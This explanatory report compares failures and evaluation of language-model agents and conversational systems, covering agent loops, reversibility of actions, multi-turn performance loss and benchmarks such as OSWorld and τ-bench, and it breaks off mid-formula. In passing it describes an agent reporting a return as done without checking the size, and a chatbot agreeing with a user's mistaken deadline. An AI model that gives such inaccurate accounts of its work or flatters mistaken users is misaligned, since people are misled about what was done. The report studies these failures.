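# How language-model agents fail and how they are evaluated, compared with conversational systems

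## What changes when a language model acts instead of only answering?

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. The software around the model determines how that text is used. In a conversational system, such as a chatbot, the text goes to a person, who reads it and decides what to do. In an agent, software executes part of the text as a command, such as a click on a web page, a line typed into a terminal, or a movement of a robot's arm. The software then sends the result back to the model, which produces the next command, and this repeats until the task ends. Both can run on the same model and share its weaknesses, but an agent can act on the model's errors. If the model is wrong about a shop's returns policy, for example, an agent can make a wrong entry in the shop's database, whereas a chatbot would only give someone a wrong answer.

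### The two loops

In a conversational system, a user writes a message, the system replies, and the user reads the reply before anything else happens. One message and its reply make up a turn. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes such systems as supplying information and recommendations while the user does the work. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) adds that people have to read each output to get any value from it, so some oversight is built in. People can still believe a wrong answer, but they have a chance to object before they act on it.

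An agent starts from a goal and goes round its own loop many times before the user looks again. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, set out the pattern that most agents still follow, in which the model alternates between thoughts and actions. A thought is text that the model writes for its own later use, such as a plan or a note on progress, and it changes nothing outside. An action goes to the environment, meaning whatever the agent acts on, and an observation comes back. One round of thought, action and observation is a step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, write it as

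s_t = (thought_t, action_t, observation_t)

and call the ordered sequence (s_1, …, s_T) a trajectory. A trajectory, or run, covers one attempt at a task from beginning to end.

A language model by itself only produces text, so another program, called the harness, has to carry out the actions. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of available tools. The model returns either a final message or a tool call, which is a structured command such as a request to list the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the harness executes it, adds the output to the text so far and queries the model again. This cycle repeats until the model returns a final message and control passes back to the user. The whole process counts as one turn, which can include hundreds of tool calls.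 Testing an agent therefore means testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

A web agent works through a browser, a computer-use agent has a whole desktop or a terminal, and an embodied agent perceives and acts through a robot in a real room or a simulated body in a simulated house. Agents in all these environments follow much the same loop, which Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* as observing, planning, acting and updating an internal record. They note that a failure can begin at any of these stages.

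A person who gives an agent a task also leaves it many small decisions, because requests tend to be vague (Mittal and colleagues give the example "fix a piece of code"). It may be a long time before anyone checks those decisions. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When Autonomous AI Tests the Limits of Oversight*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio contrasts chatbots, where "the human is in the loop", with agents that can work on a problem for hours or days.

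### Returning a pair of shoes

Suppose a woman buys two pairs of the same running shoe in one order, in sizes 41 and 42, meaning to keep whichever fits. The 41s fit, and she wants to return the 42s. The shop has the same rules as the fictional shop in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents. Customers can make only one return or exchange per delivered order, and refunds go to the original payment method or an existing gift card.

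She asks a conversational system how to return the shoes. The reply explains the policy and lists the steps: open the order, select the item, choose where the refund should go, submit the form and print the label. It might say she has sixty days to return them when the shop allows thirty, or leave out the rule that an order gets only one return. She may catch the error as she reads, or when she sees a different deadline on the shop's own page. She may also miss it, put the box aside for five weeks and lose her money. The error can do real harm, but only through what she does with the answer, because the reply itself leaves her order unchanged.

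Suppose she instead gives a web agent access to her account and tells it to return the 42s. The run might go like this.

| Step | Thought and action | Observation | A possible error | Who or what could notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The shoes should be in the latest order; open it | A page listing two pairs, sizes 41 and 42 | Opening an older order with other shoes in it | The agent, by comparing the page with the request |
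| 2 | The 42s are going back; tick a box | The same page with one box ticked | Ticking the 41s | The agent, from the page; the shop's software accepts either pair |
| 3 | The form needs a reason and a refund method; fill it in | A summary of the return | Choosing a gift card instead of her credit card | The agent, from the summary; the shop's software rejects only a payment method that is not on the account |
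| 4 | The form is complete; click "Submit" | "Return requested", and an email to the customer | Submitting with an earlier error still in the form | The shopper, if the email names the size |
| 5 | The task is done; write a final message | None; control returns to the shopper | Reporting success without having checked the size | The shopper, if she opens the order herself |

If the agent ticks the 41s at step 2, it fails at grounding, which means linking words or intentions to the right object, button or place in the environment. This is also the first mistake of the run, the earliest step that is wrong on the evidence available at that point. Rahman and colleagues judge steps without hindsight, so if the shop's page had shown the two sizes the wrong way round, the agent's choice would not count as a mistake, even though it would still return the wrong shoes.

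Each of the clicks that follow is correct on its own, since the form is complete, the card is hers and the button works. If the agent checks the summary at step 3, finds "size 41" and goes back to change it, the run shows recovery, which means solving the task despite an earlier mistake. Otherwise the run ends with a confirmation page and a polite note that the return is under way. This is a silent failure, a failed run whose last step shows no sign of trouble. The shopper might discover the mistake from the email, or when she packs the box. In τ-bench, the simulated customer sees the agent's messages but not its interactions with the shop's database. A shopper who leaves her agent to work alone is in much the same position until the final message arrives.

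The shop could also run the agent itself, in which case one tool call replaces the ticking, filling in and submitting. In τ-bench, this tool is `return_delivered_order_items`, which takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method. Each item and each product type in that shop has its own ten-digit number. The two sets of numbers are unrelated, and the agent's instructions include a warning not to confuse them. The agent can make the same errors as on the web page, but there are fewer places to catch them.

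### Four differences

An agent's errors change the world. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, concerns systems whose actions affect "external state", meaning they cause persistent changes outside the system itself. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) divides an agent's state into two layers, the text that the model works from and the world. A harness can always roll back the text by cutting off the later part, but it can roll back only some actions in the world. If the harness erased the shoe agent's whole record, the shop would still have a return request for the 41s.

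Evaluations of agents also have to check the effects of their actions. Anthropic distinguishes an agent's final message from the outcome, which is the final state of the environment. The agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A checker is the program or model that decides whether a run succeeded. Testers may count only the tasks that an agent finishes in full, which gives a rate of binary completion, or they may average the share of checkpoints passed in each task, which gives a partial score. If the order, the pair and the refund method each had one checkpoint, the shoe run that went wrong at step 2 would get a partial score of two thirds and a completion score of zero.

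An agent's earlier actions affect its later ones. Yao and colleagues write an agent's choice as π(a_t | c_t), the probability of action a_t given the context c_t, which holds every observation and action so far. A wrong action affects later ones both because it stays in the record that the model reads and because it has changed the page that the agent is looking at. After step 2 of the shoe run, the record and the page both show that the 41s are going back. A model can also take in only so much text at once. Bolin describes how Codex replaces the record with a shorter one when it grows too long, and later steps work from that.

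Conversations also have some inheritance, since the system takes in the earlier messages again at every turn, and models lose accuracy as conversations get long. But in a conversation, a person speaks between replies. The amount of inheritance in an agent's task depends on its horizon, the number of dependent actions it requires. A longer horizon gives a small error more steps in which to grow. Wang and colleagues measure horizon as the fewest actions a perfect agent would need, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't raise the count. By this measure, finding and buying a pair of wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight actions.

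When a language model acts, its environment supplies feedback that would otherwise come from a person. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* uses "ground truth" for the tool results and program output that an agent needs at each step to judge its progress. This feedback arrives at once and does not depend on anyone's patience, but it covers only what the environment's makers built it to check. In τ-bench, an agent that tries to use a payment method missing from the customer's profile gets an error message. No coded check covers the free baggage rules in the airline part of the test, so the agent has to work out for itself how many bags the passenger must pay for. Similarly, the shoe shop's software checks that the form is complete, but it has no record of which pair fits, and the shopper who knows is no longer following the agent's work.

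Some actions allow no undoing. Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes:

- Idempotent actions, in their usage, leave the world as it was; reading a file is one.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse, as when an agent creates a file and then deletes it.
- Compensable actions have no inverse but allow an acceptable repair. A traveller can cancel a booked ticket and pay a fee.
- Irreversible actions allow no repair, or only one at a prohibitive cost. Deleting the only copy of some data belongs here.

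The shoe run can pass through all four. Opening the order changes nothing, and the agent can untick a box it has ticked. Submitting the return is compensable if the shop will cancel the request. But if the 41s were the last pair and the shop has resold them after the return, the agent can't get them back. She can't return the 42s either, because the order allowed only one return and it has been used.

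Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set a stricter test for exact restoration. A full record of the prior state must exist, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so without another person's help, and no outside party may have seen, received or acted on the change. A cancelled return request arguably fails the last condition if the warehouse has already received the notice. Waghmare and Sufi also distinguish permission from reversibility. The shopper authorized the agent to submit the form, but that doesn't determine whether she can undo a mistake. Bad advice is easier to undo because she can simply disregard it if she hasn't yet acted on it.

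### Products that both converse and act

Chatbots and agents differ by degree. Hayum and colleagues describe a pure chatbot as a system with no tools, memory or external interactions, and they accept that the distinction becomes less clear as developers add capabilities. A chatbot that searches the web may already count as an agent. A system can also use tools without letting the model decide what to do. Anthropic calls a system an "agent" only if the model directs its own process, and a "workflow" if programmers have set the steps in advance.

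Customer support falls between answering and acting, because the system looks up orders and issues refunds while it converses with the customer. In τ-bench's shop, the agent must list the details of any return and get an explicit "yes" before it makes the change. The shopper would read "size 41" before the agent submitted anything, and would have the same chance to object as the reader of a chatbot's answer, though people may not use such chances well.

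A product's place on this scale depends mostly on how many actions it takes between human checks and how much those actions can change. A chatbot with a search tool takes a few actions and changes almost nothing. A support agent that asks before every refund also takes only a few actions between checks, but some of them move money. A coding agent that works overnight with write access to a company's files ranks high on both measures, even if its user started it from the same kind of chat window.

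## How do conversational systems fail, and how are they evaluated?

Researchers have studied the errors of chatbots for longer than those of agents, and their work provides a baseline for the comparison.

### Types of error

*CoPrUS* (2024), a paper on generating realistic test dialogues, defines a conversational error as a deviation from how a conversation should be. This definition requires a standard for conversation, and early researchers took theirs from the philosopher Paul Grice, whose maxims ask speakers to be informative, truthful, relevant and clear. But the maxims describe conversations between people, and chat systems made errors that fitted them badly. *Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) therefore merged a list of errors derived from Grice with one built by clustering more than 1,500 written comments on what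 chat systems had done wrong.

The merged list has 17 types of error at four levels: the single utterance, the response to the user's last message, the wider context, and society. At each level it separates errors of form from errors of content. A system that says it likes sports when asked what it eats makes an error of form, because its reply doesn't fit the question. If it is asked whether it has favourite sweets and replies only "yes", the error is one of content, because the reply fits the question but doesn't tell the person what they wanted to know.

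Annotators applied the merged list more consistently than the list derived from Grice, though they still often disagreed about the type of error. Two experts used the merged list to label 599 faulty utterances from three Japanese chat systems and reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.567, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They had reached 0.186 with the list derived from Grice.

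*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) uses that taxonomy as a source for an evaluation method called ABC-Eval. People read every chatbot turn and mark whether each of 16 behaviours is present. Some are faults, such as inventing a fact, and others are not, such as asking a follow-up question. This gives a rate for each behaviour, such as the share of turns in which a chatbot contradicts itself.

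The table lists five errors typical of current systems. For each error, it gives the nearest label in each scheme and an example involving the shopper who wants to return her size 42 shoes.

| Error | Example | 2021 taxonomy | ABC-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | The system gives her sixty days to return the shoes when the shop allows thirty | Wrong information | Fact contradiction |
| Ignored or contradicted context | She has said that the 41s fit, and the system explains how to send back the 41s | Contradiction | Partner contradiction |
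| Misread intent | She wants her money back, and the system explains how to exchange the 42s | Ignore expectation | No close match |
| Premature answer | The system lists the steps before it knows whether she has already used her one return | No close match | No close match |
| Agreement with a mistaken user | She says that she has sixty days, and the system agrees | No close match | No close match |

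Neither scheme has a label for premature answers, probably because the chatbots of the time mostly made small talk rather than completing tasks. Agreement with a mistaken user, which researchers call sycophancy, is even harder to label. Both schemes count contradicting the user as an error, and an annotator who doesn't know the shop's real deadline would see nothing wrong with the system's agreement. Models can also perform worse after a user challenges their answers, as an earlier experiment cited in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) found.

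### Methods of evaluation

The oldest method is to ask people to rate conversations. In the study by Finch and colleagues, raters scored whole dialogues or single turns from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including consistency, relevance and how engaging the chatbot was. Such scores are subjective and vary widely. The eight qualities also don't include factual accuracy, so a rater who doesn't know a company's return policy might give high marks to a confident wrong answer about it.

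Raters can instead compare two dialogues side by side and choose the better one. With pairwise preference, raters don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, but the result is only a ranking, so one system can win even if both get the return deadline wrong.

In a scripted multi-turn test, the testers write the user's messages in advance, so every system faces the same questions. But the next message is the same even if the system has just asked for a missing detail. Laban and colleagues object that most multi-turn tests are "episodic", meaning that each message sets a subtask that testers can mark on its own, so a system can pass without combining details from several messages. Conversations whose requirements accumulate are harder. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), six models wrote code over eight turns. In 40–73% of the tasks, depending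 on the model, the code lost some behaviour that had been correct earlier, and later turns rarely restored it.

A simulated user, like the customer in τ-bench, is a second language model that plays the person and replies to the system. Simulated users make it practical to run thousands of conversations, but they are more orderly than people. The simulated users in Laban and colleagues' study never misunderstood a term, gave up in frustration or asked for something impossible.

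Language models can also act as judges. A typical prompt, reproduced in *Towards Automated Error Discovery* (2025), gives the judge the dialogue and a list of error types with definitions. It tells the judge to look for errors only in the last utterance, name up to three types and rate the reply from 1 to 5. A judge can make the same mistakes as the system it judges. When *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automated Dialogue Analysis* (2023) tested ChatGPT as a judge, the model often overlooked earlier turns, and in one case it accepted a question as new although the user had already answered it. Newer judges seem to do better. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) reports at least 90% agreement between GPT-5 and human annotators.

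If a task has a checkable answer, testers can run the code or compare the number instead of using a judge. This depends more on facts than on taste, but it leaves out most of what people talk to chatbots about. There is no settled standard for evaluating conversational systems. Braggaar, Liebrecht and colleagues reviewed 122 studies of dialogue systems built for practical tasks to encourage a more critical approach to evaluation.

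### The lost-in-conversation experiment

People often start with an incomplete request and add details as they go. Laban and colleagues measured how much worse models do when this happens. They took 600 instructions from existing tests, covering six kinds of task: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving arithmetic problems, captioning tables and summarizing sets of documents. They split each instruction into "shards", short messages that together carry the same information. They used a language model to draft the splits, then reviewed and edited them.

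In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to get to 60. In the sharded version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, then mentions his sister, the 20 snowballs an hour, the target of 60 and the melting in separate messages. If a model answers before the user mentions the melting, its answer will probably be three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt every hour, so Jay gains only twelve.

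Each instruction ran under three conditions:

- Full: the model received the original instruction in one message.
- Sharded: GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per turn. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, so a model could make several attempts.
- Concatenated: the model received all the shards at once, as a list. This condition shows whether the splitting itself lost any information.

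The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran each instruction ten times per condition. This came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations.

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction arrived in pieces, with scores falling by an average of 39% relative to those with the full instruction. The losses ranged from about a third to a half, and the strongest models lost about the same share as much smaller ones. When the pieces were joined together, the models kept 95.1% of their full-instruction scores, so the rewording explains little of the drop.

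A lower average can mean that a model has become worse at a task or that it has become less consistent. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the scores S_1, …, S_N, each between 0 and 100, from N runs of the same instruction:

average performance P = (S_1 + … + S_N) / N

aptitude A = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability U = 90th percentile of the scores − 10th percentile of the scores

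Aptitude estimates how well the model does in its best runs, and unreliability is the gap in scores between its good and bad runs. Both are averages of per-instruction values.

In their example, a model always solves nine of ten instructions and never solves the tenth, so its average performance (P) and aptitude (A) are both 90 and its unreliability (U) is 0. In conversation, its average falls to 60. If it always solves six instructions and never solves the other four, its aptitude has fallen to 60 and its unreliability is still 0. If it instead solves each of the nine in six or seven runs out of ten, its aptitude is still 90 but its unreliability has risen to 90. A user could get a good answer from the unreliable model by starting again, but not from the less able one.

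In the experiment, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. In sharded conversations, a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction were about 50 points apart. Setting the randomness of text generation to its minimum reduced unreliability a great deal with full instructions but much less in conversation, where it stayed at around 30 points in the two models tested. A small difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

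Models tended to do worse when they answered early. In the math and code tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues think the models fill gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their own wrong attempts. This evidence is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control when the models answered. They also found that the models neglected the middle of the conversation and wrote long replies, which left more room for assumptions.

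Two messages were enough to produce the effect in a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. But it didn't appear when the same two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, because they could translate each new pair without revising the rest. The effect seems to occur only in tasks where a late detail changes the whole answer. For such tasks, Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation with everything they have said collected in one message.

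### Lost capability or misread intent?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, accept that the drop is real but dispute its cause. In their view, the models can still do the tasks but misread what the user wants. They write the probability of a response R, given the conversation so far C, as a sum over the possible intents I:

P(R | C) = Σ_I P(R | I) · P(I | C)

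P(R | I) is the model's ability to carry out a known intent, and P(I | C) is its ability to infer the intent from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that the loss comes from the second. They consider a model's early guesses rational, because training rewards models for being helpful. They also point out that the simulated users don't correct wrong assumptions, so a model may treat the next message as confirmation of its guess.

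Their remedy is a mediator, a language model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request before the assistant sees it. The mediator follows rules that another model extracted from pairs of failed conversations and successful single messages. On four of the original tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged about 91% with full instructions, 48.5% with shards, and 72.6% with shards and the mediator. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because a memory tool that retrieved facts from earlier in the conversation raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6% to 56.5%, while the mediator raised it to 73.9%.

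These results support part of the argument, since a model that recovers when it gets a clearer request must have kept much of its ability. But Liu and colleagues also claim that larger or better-trained models can't close the gap, because the conversation lacks the information they would need. That doesn't fit the experiment, in which the user has revealed every shard by the last turn of a full-length conversation. Models that receive the same shards as a list do almost as well as with the original instruction. Models can also be better or worse at working out what someone wants from scattered messages. The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, since Laban and colleagues had themselves found only a small loss in the models' best runs.

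A third explanation is that the model's own earlier replies cause errors, because they stay in the text it reads at every turn. Huang and colleagues repeated the sharded math test with those replies replaced by a placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. In some of the failed conversations, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns into the final answer.

Huang and colleagues also found carry-over from earlier replies in logs of real conversations. One user asked for code that used UMAP, a method for plotting complex data, and later asked to use t-SNE instead. The model kept a setting from the UMAP code, which introduced a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5, used as the judge, found carry-over in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%) and in 59 of 150 conversations. When the researchers took the flagged cases in the three most common categories and replaced the earlier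 replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge no longer found any carry-over. This suggests that the length of the conversation did not cause the problem, though the result was partly guaranteed because code can't carry over from a reply that has been removed.

Deleting all of a model's earlier replies helps some conversations and harms others. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed 2,973 sharded conversations with every earlier model reply replaced by "Acknowledged". The average score rose only from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 50.9% of the failed conversations into successes and 14.7% of the successful ones into failures. Scores rose a lot on tool-calling tasks but fell on code tasks, perhaps because an earlier draft of a program contains work worth keeping.

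Li and colleagues also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had produced worse results than the full instruction. In 63.7% of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Some of these improvements were luck, since repeated runs with the same replacement didn't always give the same result. But in a smaller control with one model, replacing a reply helped more on average than rerunning the conversation.

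The three accounts are compatible. A model may misread an incomplete request and give a wrong answer, which then influences its later replies. A person who notices the error can help by pointing it out. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves without outside feedback, but can often fix an error once they know where it is.

### Results with newer models

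The original 15 models are now old, but several studies from the second half of 2026 found the same kind of loss in newer ones. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) made the conversations more realistic by letting the simulated user change their mind. The user might ask for a restaurant in New York, add that they are vegan, switch to Brooklyn and then ask to book a table. After six such changes, GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on arithmetic problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 98.0% to 82.0%. The older GPT 5.1 scored 82.0% under the same conditions, so GPT 5.5 was no better at this. The losses were smaller on database queries, where GPT 5.5 fell from 80.0% to 71.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 75.0% to 72.0%.

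Li and colleagues stayed closer to the original test. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 13.7 points lower on sharded instructions than on full ones, and Grok 4.5 scored 16.4 points lower, compared with a drop of 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. Grok 4.5 had the highest score on full instructions but not the smallest drop.

In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) tested systems that search a collection of documents before answering. They split up questions that require several facts and simulated 1.5 million conversations with ten models. When the search used every user message so far, scores fell by 11.7% on average. Much of this drop came from the search, because some search methods found worse documents when questions were worded conversationally. Unreliability rose by 47%, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points, so inconsistency was again the larger problem. Gemma-4-31B lost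 only 0.7 points on average, although its unreliability nearly doubled.

Liu and colleagues argued for a fixed limit partly because models of all sizes in the original experiment kept about 60% of their scores. In the newer tests, the losses vary considerably between models and tasks, which is evidence against a fixed limit and suggests that training and design can reduce the losses. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't known how much of the problem remains in those models.

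### From a wrong answer to harm

These tests use problems that researchers chose for their checkable answers. *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) instead uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, and a judge scores each reply from 0 to 100. GPT-5 averaged 75.2 on opening questions and 59.0 on follow-ups. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2, and Claude Haiku had lost 25 points by the third question. The follow-ups may be harder, which is difficult to check because the test has no version in which the patient asks everything at once. Whatever the cause, a good first answer gives a patient reason to trust the next one, even though it is likely to be worse.

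Like the wrong return deadline, a wrong reply about a medicine does harm only if the person believes it and acts on it, for example by taking the wrong dose or putting off seeing a doctor. The person may doubt the reply first, or learn of the error from a leaflet or a pharmacist. These safeguards are weakest for people who can't judge the answer themselves, who also have the most reason to ask. The scores measure the quality of the replies, not how many people would believe the bad ones and act on them.

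## How are agents tested, and how far can the scores be trusted?

A tester can grade a chatbot's reply by reading it, but to test an agent, the tester has to give it an environment to act in and then check what it did. Researchers do this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with an environment and a checker, and they publish the share of tasks each agent completes. Most claims about how good agents have become are based on these scores.

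### The parts of a test environment

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a popular benchmark for computer-use agents. In its 369 tasks, the agent edits documents, changes settings, browses the web and manages files on a desktop computer.

Each task begins from a state that the testers can restore. In OSWorld this is a virtual machine, a whole computer simulated in software, and a configuration file determines which programs and documents are open on it. A set-up error can ruin a task before the agent starts. In one task, the user wants a screenshot copied to wherever their cursor is, so the set-up script presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. This works only if the word processor has finished loading, and for a long time nothing guaranteed that it had, according to *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) by XLANG Lab, the University of Hong Kong group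 that maintains the benchmark.

The agent then gets an instruction in everyday language, such as a request to reopen the last closed browser tab. It sees screenshots or a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, and it writes short Python commands to move the mouse and press keys. A step limit, usually 100 in recent results, keeps a stuck agent from running indefinitely. When the run ends, the harness fetches the relevant files or settings from the machine and passes them to the checker, which in OSWorld is a small program.

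WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, has the same parts. Its 812 tasks take place on copies of a shop, a forum and other kinds of websites. The testers host these copies, so they can reset them between runs and no real shop receives an order.

### What the checkers inspect

In one WebArena task, the agent has to look through the top ten posts about books on a forum and find the ones that recommend a single book. It reports its findings in a final message. The checker inspects only that message, comparing it with text that the testers wrote in advance. It has no record of which posts the agent opened, so a lucky guess would count as much as a careful reading. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agent correctly listed all five recommendations but the checker scored it as a failure.

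Other WebArena tasks require a change to a site. For these, the checker can look at the address of the page where the agent finished, or run a program that reads particular parts of a page. Suppose a similar task asked the agent to return the size 42 shoes. The program could open the order after the run and read the size, the refund method and the status of the return. If it checked only for the words "Return requested", an agent that returned the size 41 shoes instead would pass.

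An OSWorld task shows how little a checker may inspect. The user asks the agent to zoom out a little on a spreadsheet because the cells are too big to click on. The checker passes the run if the final zoom level is below the starting level of 260%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that a run would still pass if the agent clicked the wrong spot on the zoom bar and shrank the sheet to a useless 10%.

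A checker can also be too strict. In another OSWorld task, the user asks to see the rental cars available at Boston's airport from the 10th to the 11th of next month, sorted by number of seats. The checker requires the time to be noon on both dates, although the user never mentioned a time. An agent that chose 10 a.m. would fail even though it had done what the user asked.

Unlike the people and models who grade a chatbot's replies, a checker that reads the state of a machine isn't affected by what the agent writes about its own work, and it gives the same result each time for the same state. But it covers only what its author thought of, whereas a human or model judge can notice a problem that nobody anticipated. OSWorld's checkers also don't check how the agent reached the final state, so an agent that deleted an unrelated file along the way would normally lose no points. Unlike a saved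 reply, a test environment can also change over time in ways that break the test. One OSWorld task asked the agent to find a cheap hotel on TripAdvisor, and its checker looked for elements at exact positions in the page's code, so a redesign of the site would have made the task impossible to pass.

### OSWorld from 12% to 90%

In 2024 the best model that Xie and colleagues tested completed 12.24% of the OSWorld tasks, while people completed 72.36%. The models' main weaknesses were grounding (locating the right elements on the screen) and knowledge of how the programs worked.

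The benchmark itself also had problems. XLANG Lab had spent more than 400 hours checking the tasks before release, but AI companies and other users still reported about 300 problems. Some websites had changed or had started to block automated visitors. Some instructions were vague, and many checkers rejected valid solutions. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the checker accepted only one way of treating the empty line between them. The lab had marked another task, changing the background of a code editor, as impossible, but agents found an extension that did it. A team of about ten people took two months to fix the reported problems, and the lab released the result as OSWorld-Verified in July 2025.

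Repairs like these can raise scores even if agents stay the same. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, a review of 27 papers on agent failures, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) warn against confusing real progress with corrections of earlier measurement error. Scores for OpenAI's computer-use model allow a rough check of the repair's effect. With a limit of 50 steps, the model scored 32.6% on the original tasks, according to Steel.dev's *OSWorld* leaderboard, and 31.3% on the repaired ones. The two tests may have used different versions of the model and different harnesses, but the similar scores suggest that the repair explains little of the rise since 2024.

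The later official results appear on Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, a copy of the results that the OSWorld team keeps.

| Date | Who or what did the tasks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Best early model | 12.2% |
| 2024 | People | 72.4% |
| July 2025 | CoACT-1, an agent built from several models | 60.8% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| December 2025 | Agent S3 with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, ten attempts per task | 72.6% |
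| April 2026 | Holo3, a model specialized for computer use | 80.4% |
| July 2026 | Intelligence-Indeed Agent, which can also run code | 90.2% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5, using only screenshots, mouse and keyboard | 86.0% |

In December 2025, Agent S3 became the first agent on this list to exceed the human figure. Developers' own tests give similar scores to the official ones. Anthropic reported 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5, the restricted version of Fable 5, in its June 2026 system card, a document published with a new model. In October 2026, Steel.dev's list of mostly self-reported results ranked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max first at 86.1%.

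The best agents now clearly do better on this test than the people in the original study. But those people were college students, and some probably had to learn a program such as the image editor GIMP during the test. They also worked on the original tasks, before the repair. A skilled office worker who uses the programs every day would presumably have scored higher than they did.

### What an OSWorld score measures

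Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld when the best scores were close to 70%. One reviewer inspected every task, and the other checked a random sample. They concluded that a near-perfect score would show that a model can carry out simple, realistic tasks on a Linux computer with common open-source programs. Scores have since come close to that level.

Most of the tasks are short. The median task takes six actions, such as clicks and text entries, and only 5% take more than 50. A typical task is to fill the background of an open image with green, while grading a set of multiple-choice exams and entering the marks in a spreadsheet takes 104 actions. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an agent can do work that lasts for hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a successor with 108 much longer tasks, instead of OSWorld-Verified.

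Much of OSWorld, a benchmark for computer use, doesn't require pointing and clicking. About 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, and in another 30% the agent can replace most of the clicking with a script. For example, a person asked to fill each blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value from the cell above would probably do it by hand, but a model can write a few lines of Python. That is a legitimate way to do the task, but it means a model's score can rise because it has become better at programming, even if it is no better at navigating a screen.

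Many instructions are also ambiguous. One asks the agent to align the first textbox on three slides to the right, center and left. The user might mean the text or the box around it, and on two of the slides the boxes are in groups, so it isn't obvious which counts as the first. One of Epoch AI's reviewers thought the task was hopelessly ambiguous, while the other correctly guessed what would pass the checker. Working out what someone means is useful in an assistant, but it is a different skill from operating a computer.

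Epoch AI also judged that about 10% of the tasks had errors serious enough to make them invalid, which it considers normal for an AI benchmark. Most testers use a version of OSWorld with 361 tasks, which leaves out eight that depend on Google Drive, so about 36 of the tasks they use would be faulty. The two best official results, 90.2% and 86.0%, differ by only about 15 tasks. XLANG Lab may have fixed some of the faulty tasks since the review, but it also keeps changing the test. After July 2025 it changed about 10% of the instructions, so two scores from different months may not come from the same test.

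### Talking to a customer and changing a database

τ-bench, whose return rules apply in the shoe example, tests conversation and action together. The simulated customer reveals the details of a request over several messages, and the agent has to ask for whatever is missing, apply the shop's policy and call the right tools. When the conversation ends, the checker compares the shop's database with the database that the correct changes would have produced. If the customer also needed some information, such as the amount of a refund, the checker looks for it in the agent's messages.

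This design avoids much of the subjectivity of grading a conversation. An agent that is pleasant throughout still fails if it returns the 41s. But the simulated customer can also make mistakes, such as giving the wrong order number, and these can lower the agent's score. A successor, τ²-bench (2025), adds tasks in which the customer also has to act. In its telecom tasks, the simulated customer changes settings on their own phone while the agent guides them and makes the other changes in the company's systems.

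Most scores give the success rate for a single try at each task. A shop that handles thousands of returns also needs to know whether its agent will get the same request right every time. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k with τ-bench, the share of tasks that an agent can be expected to complete in all of k tries. If p_i is the chance of success on task i in one try, and there are N tasks, then for independent tries

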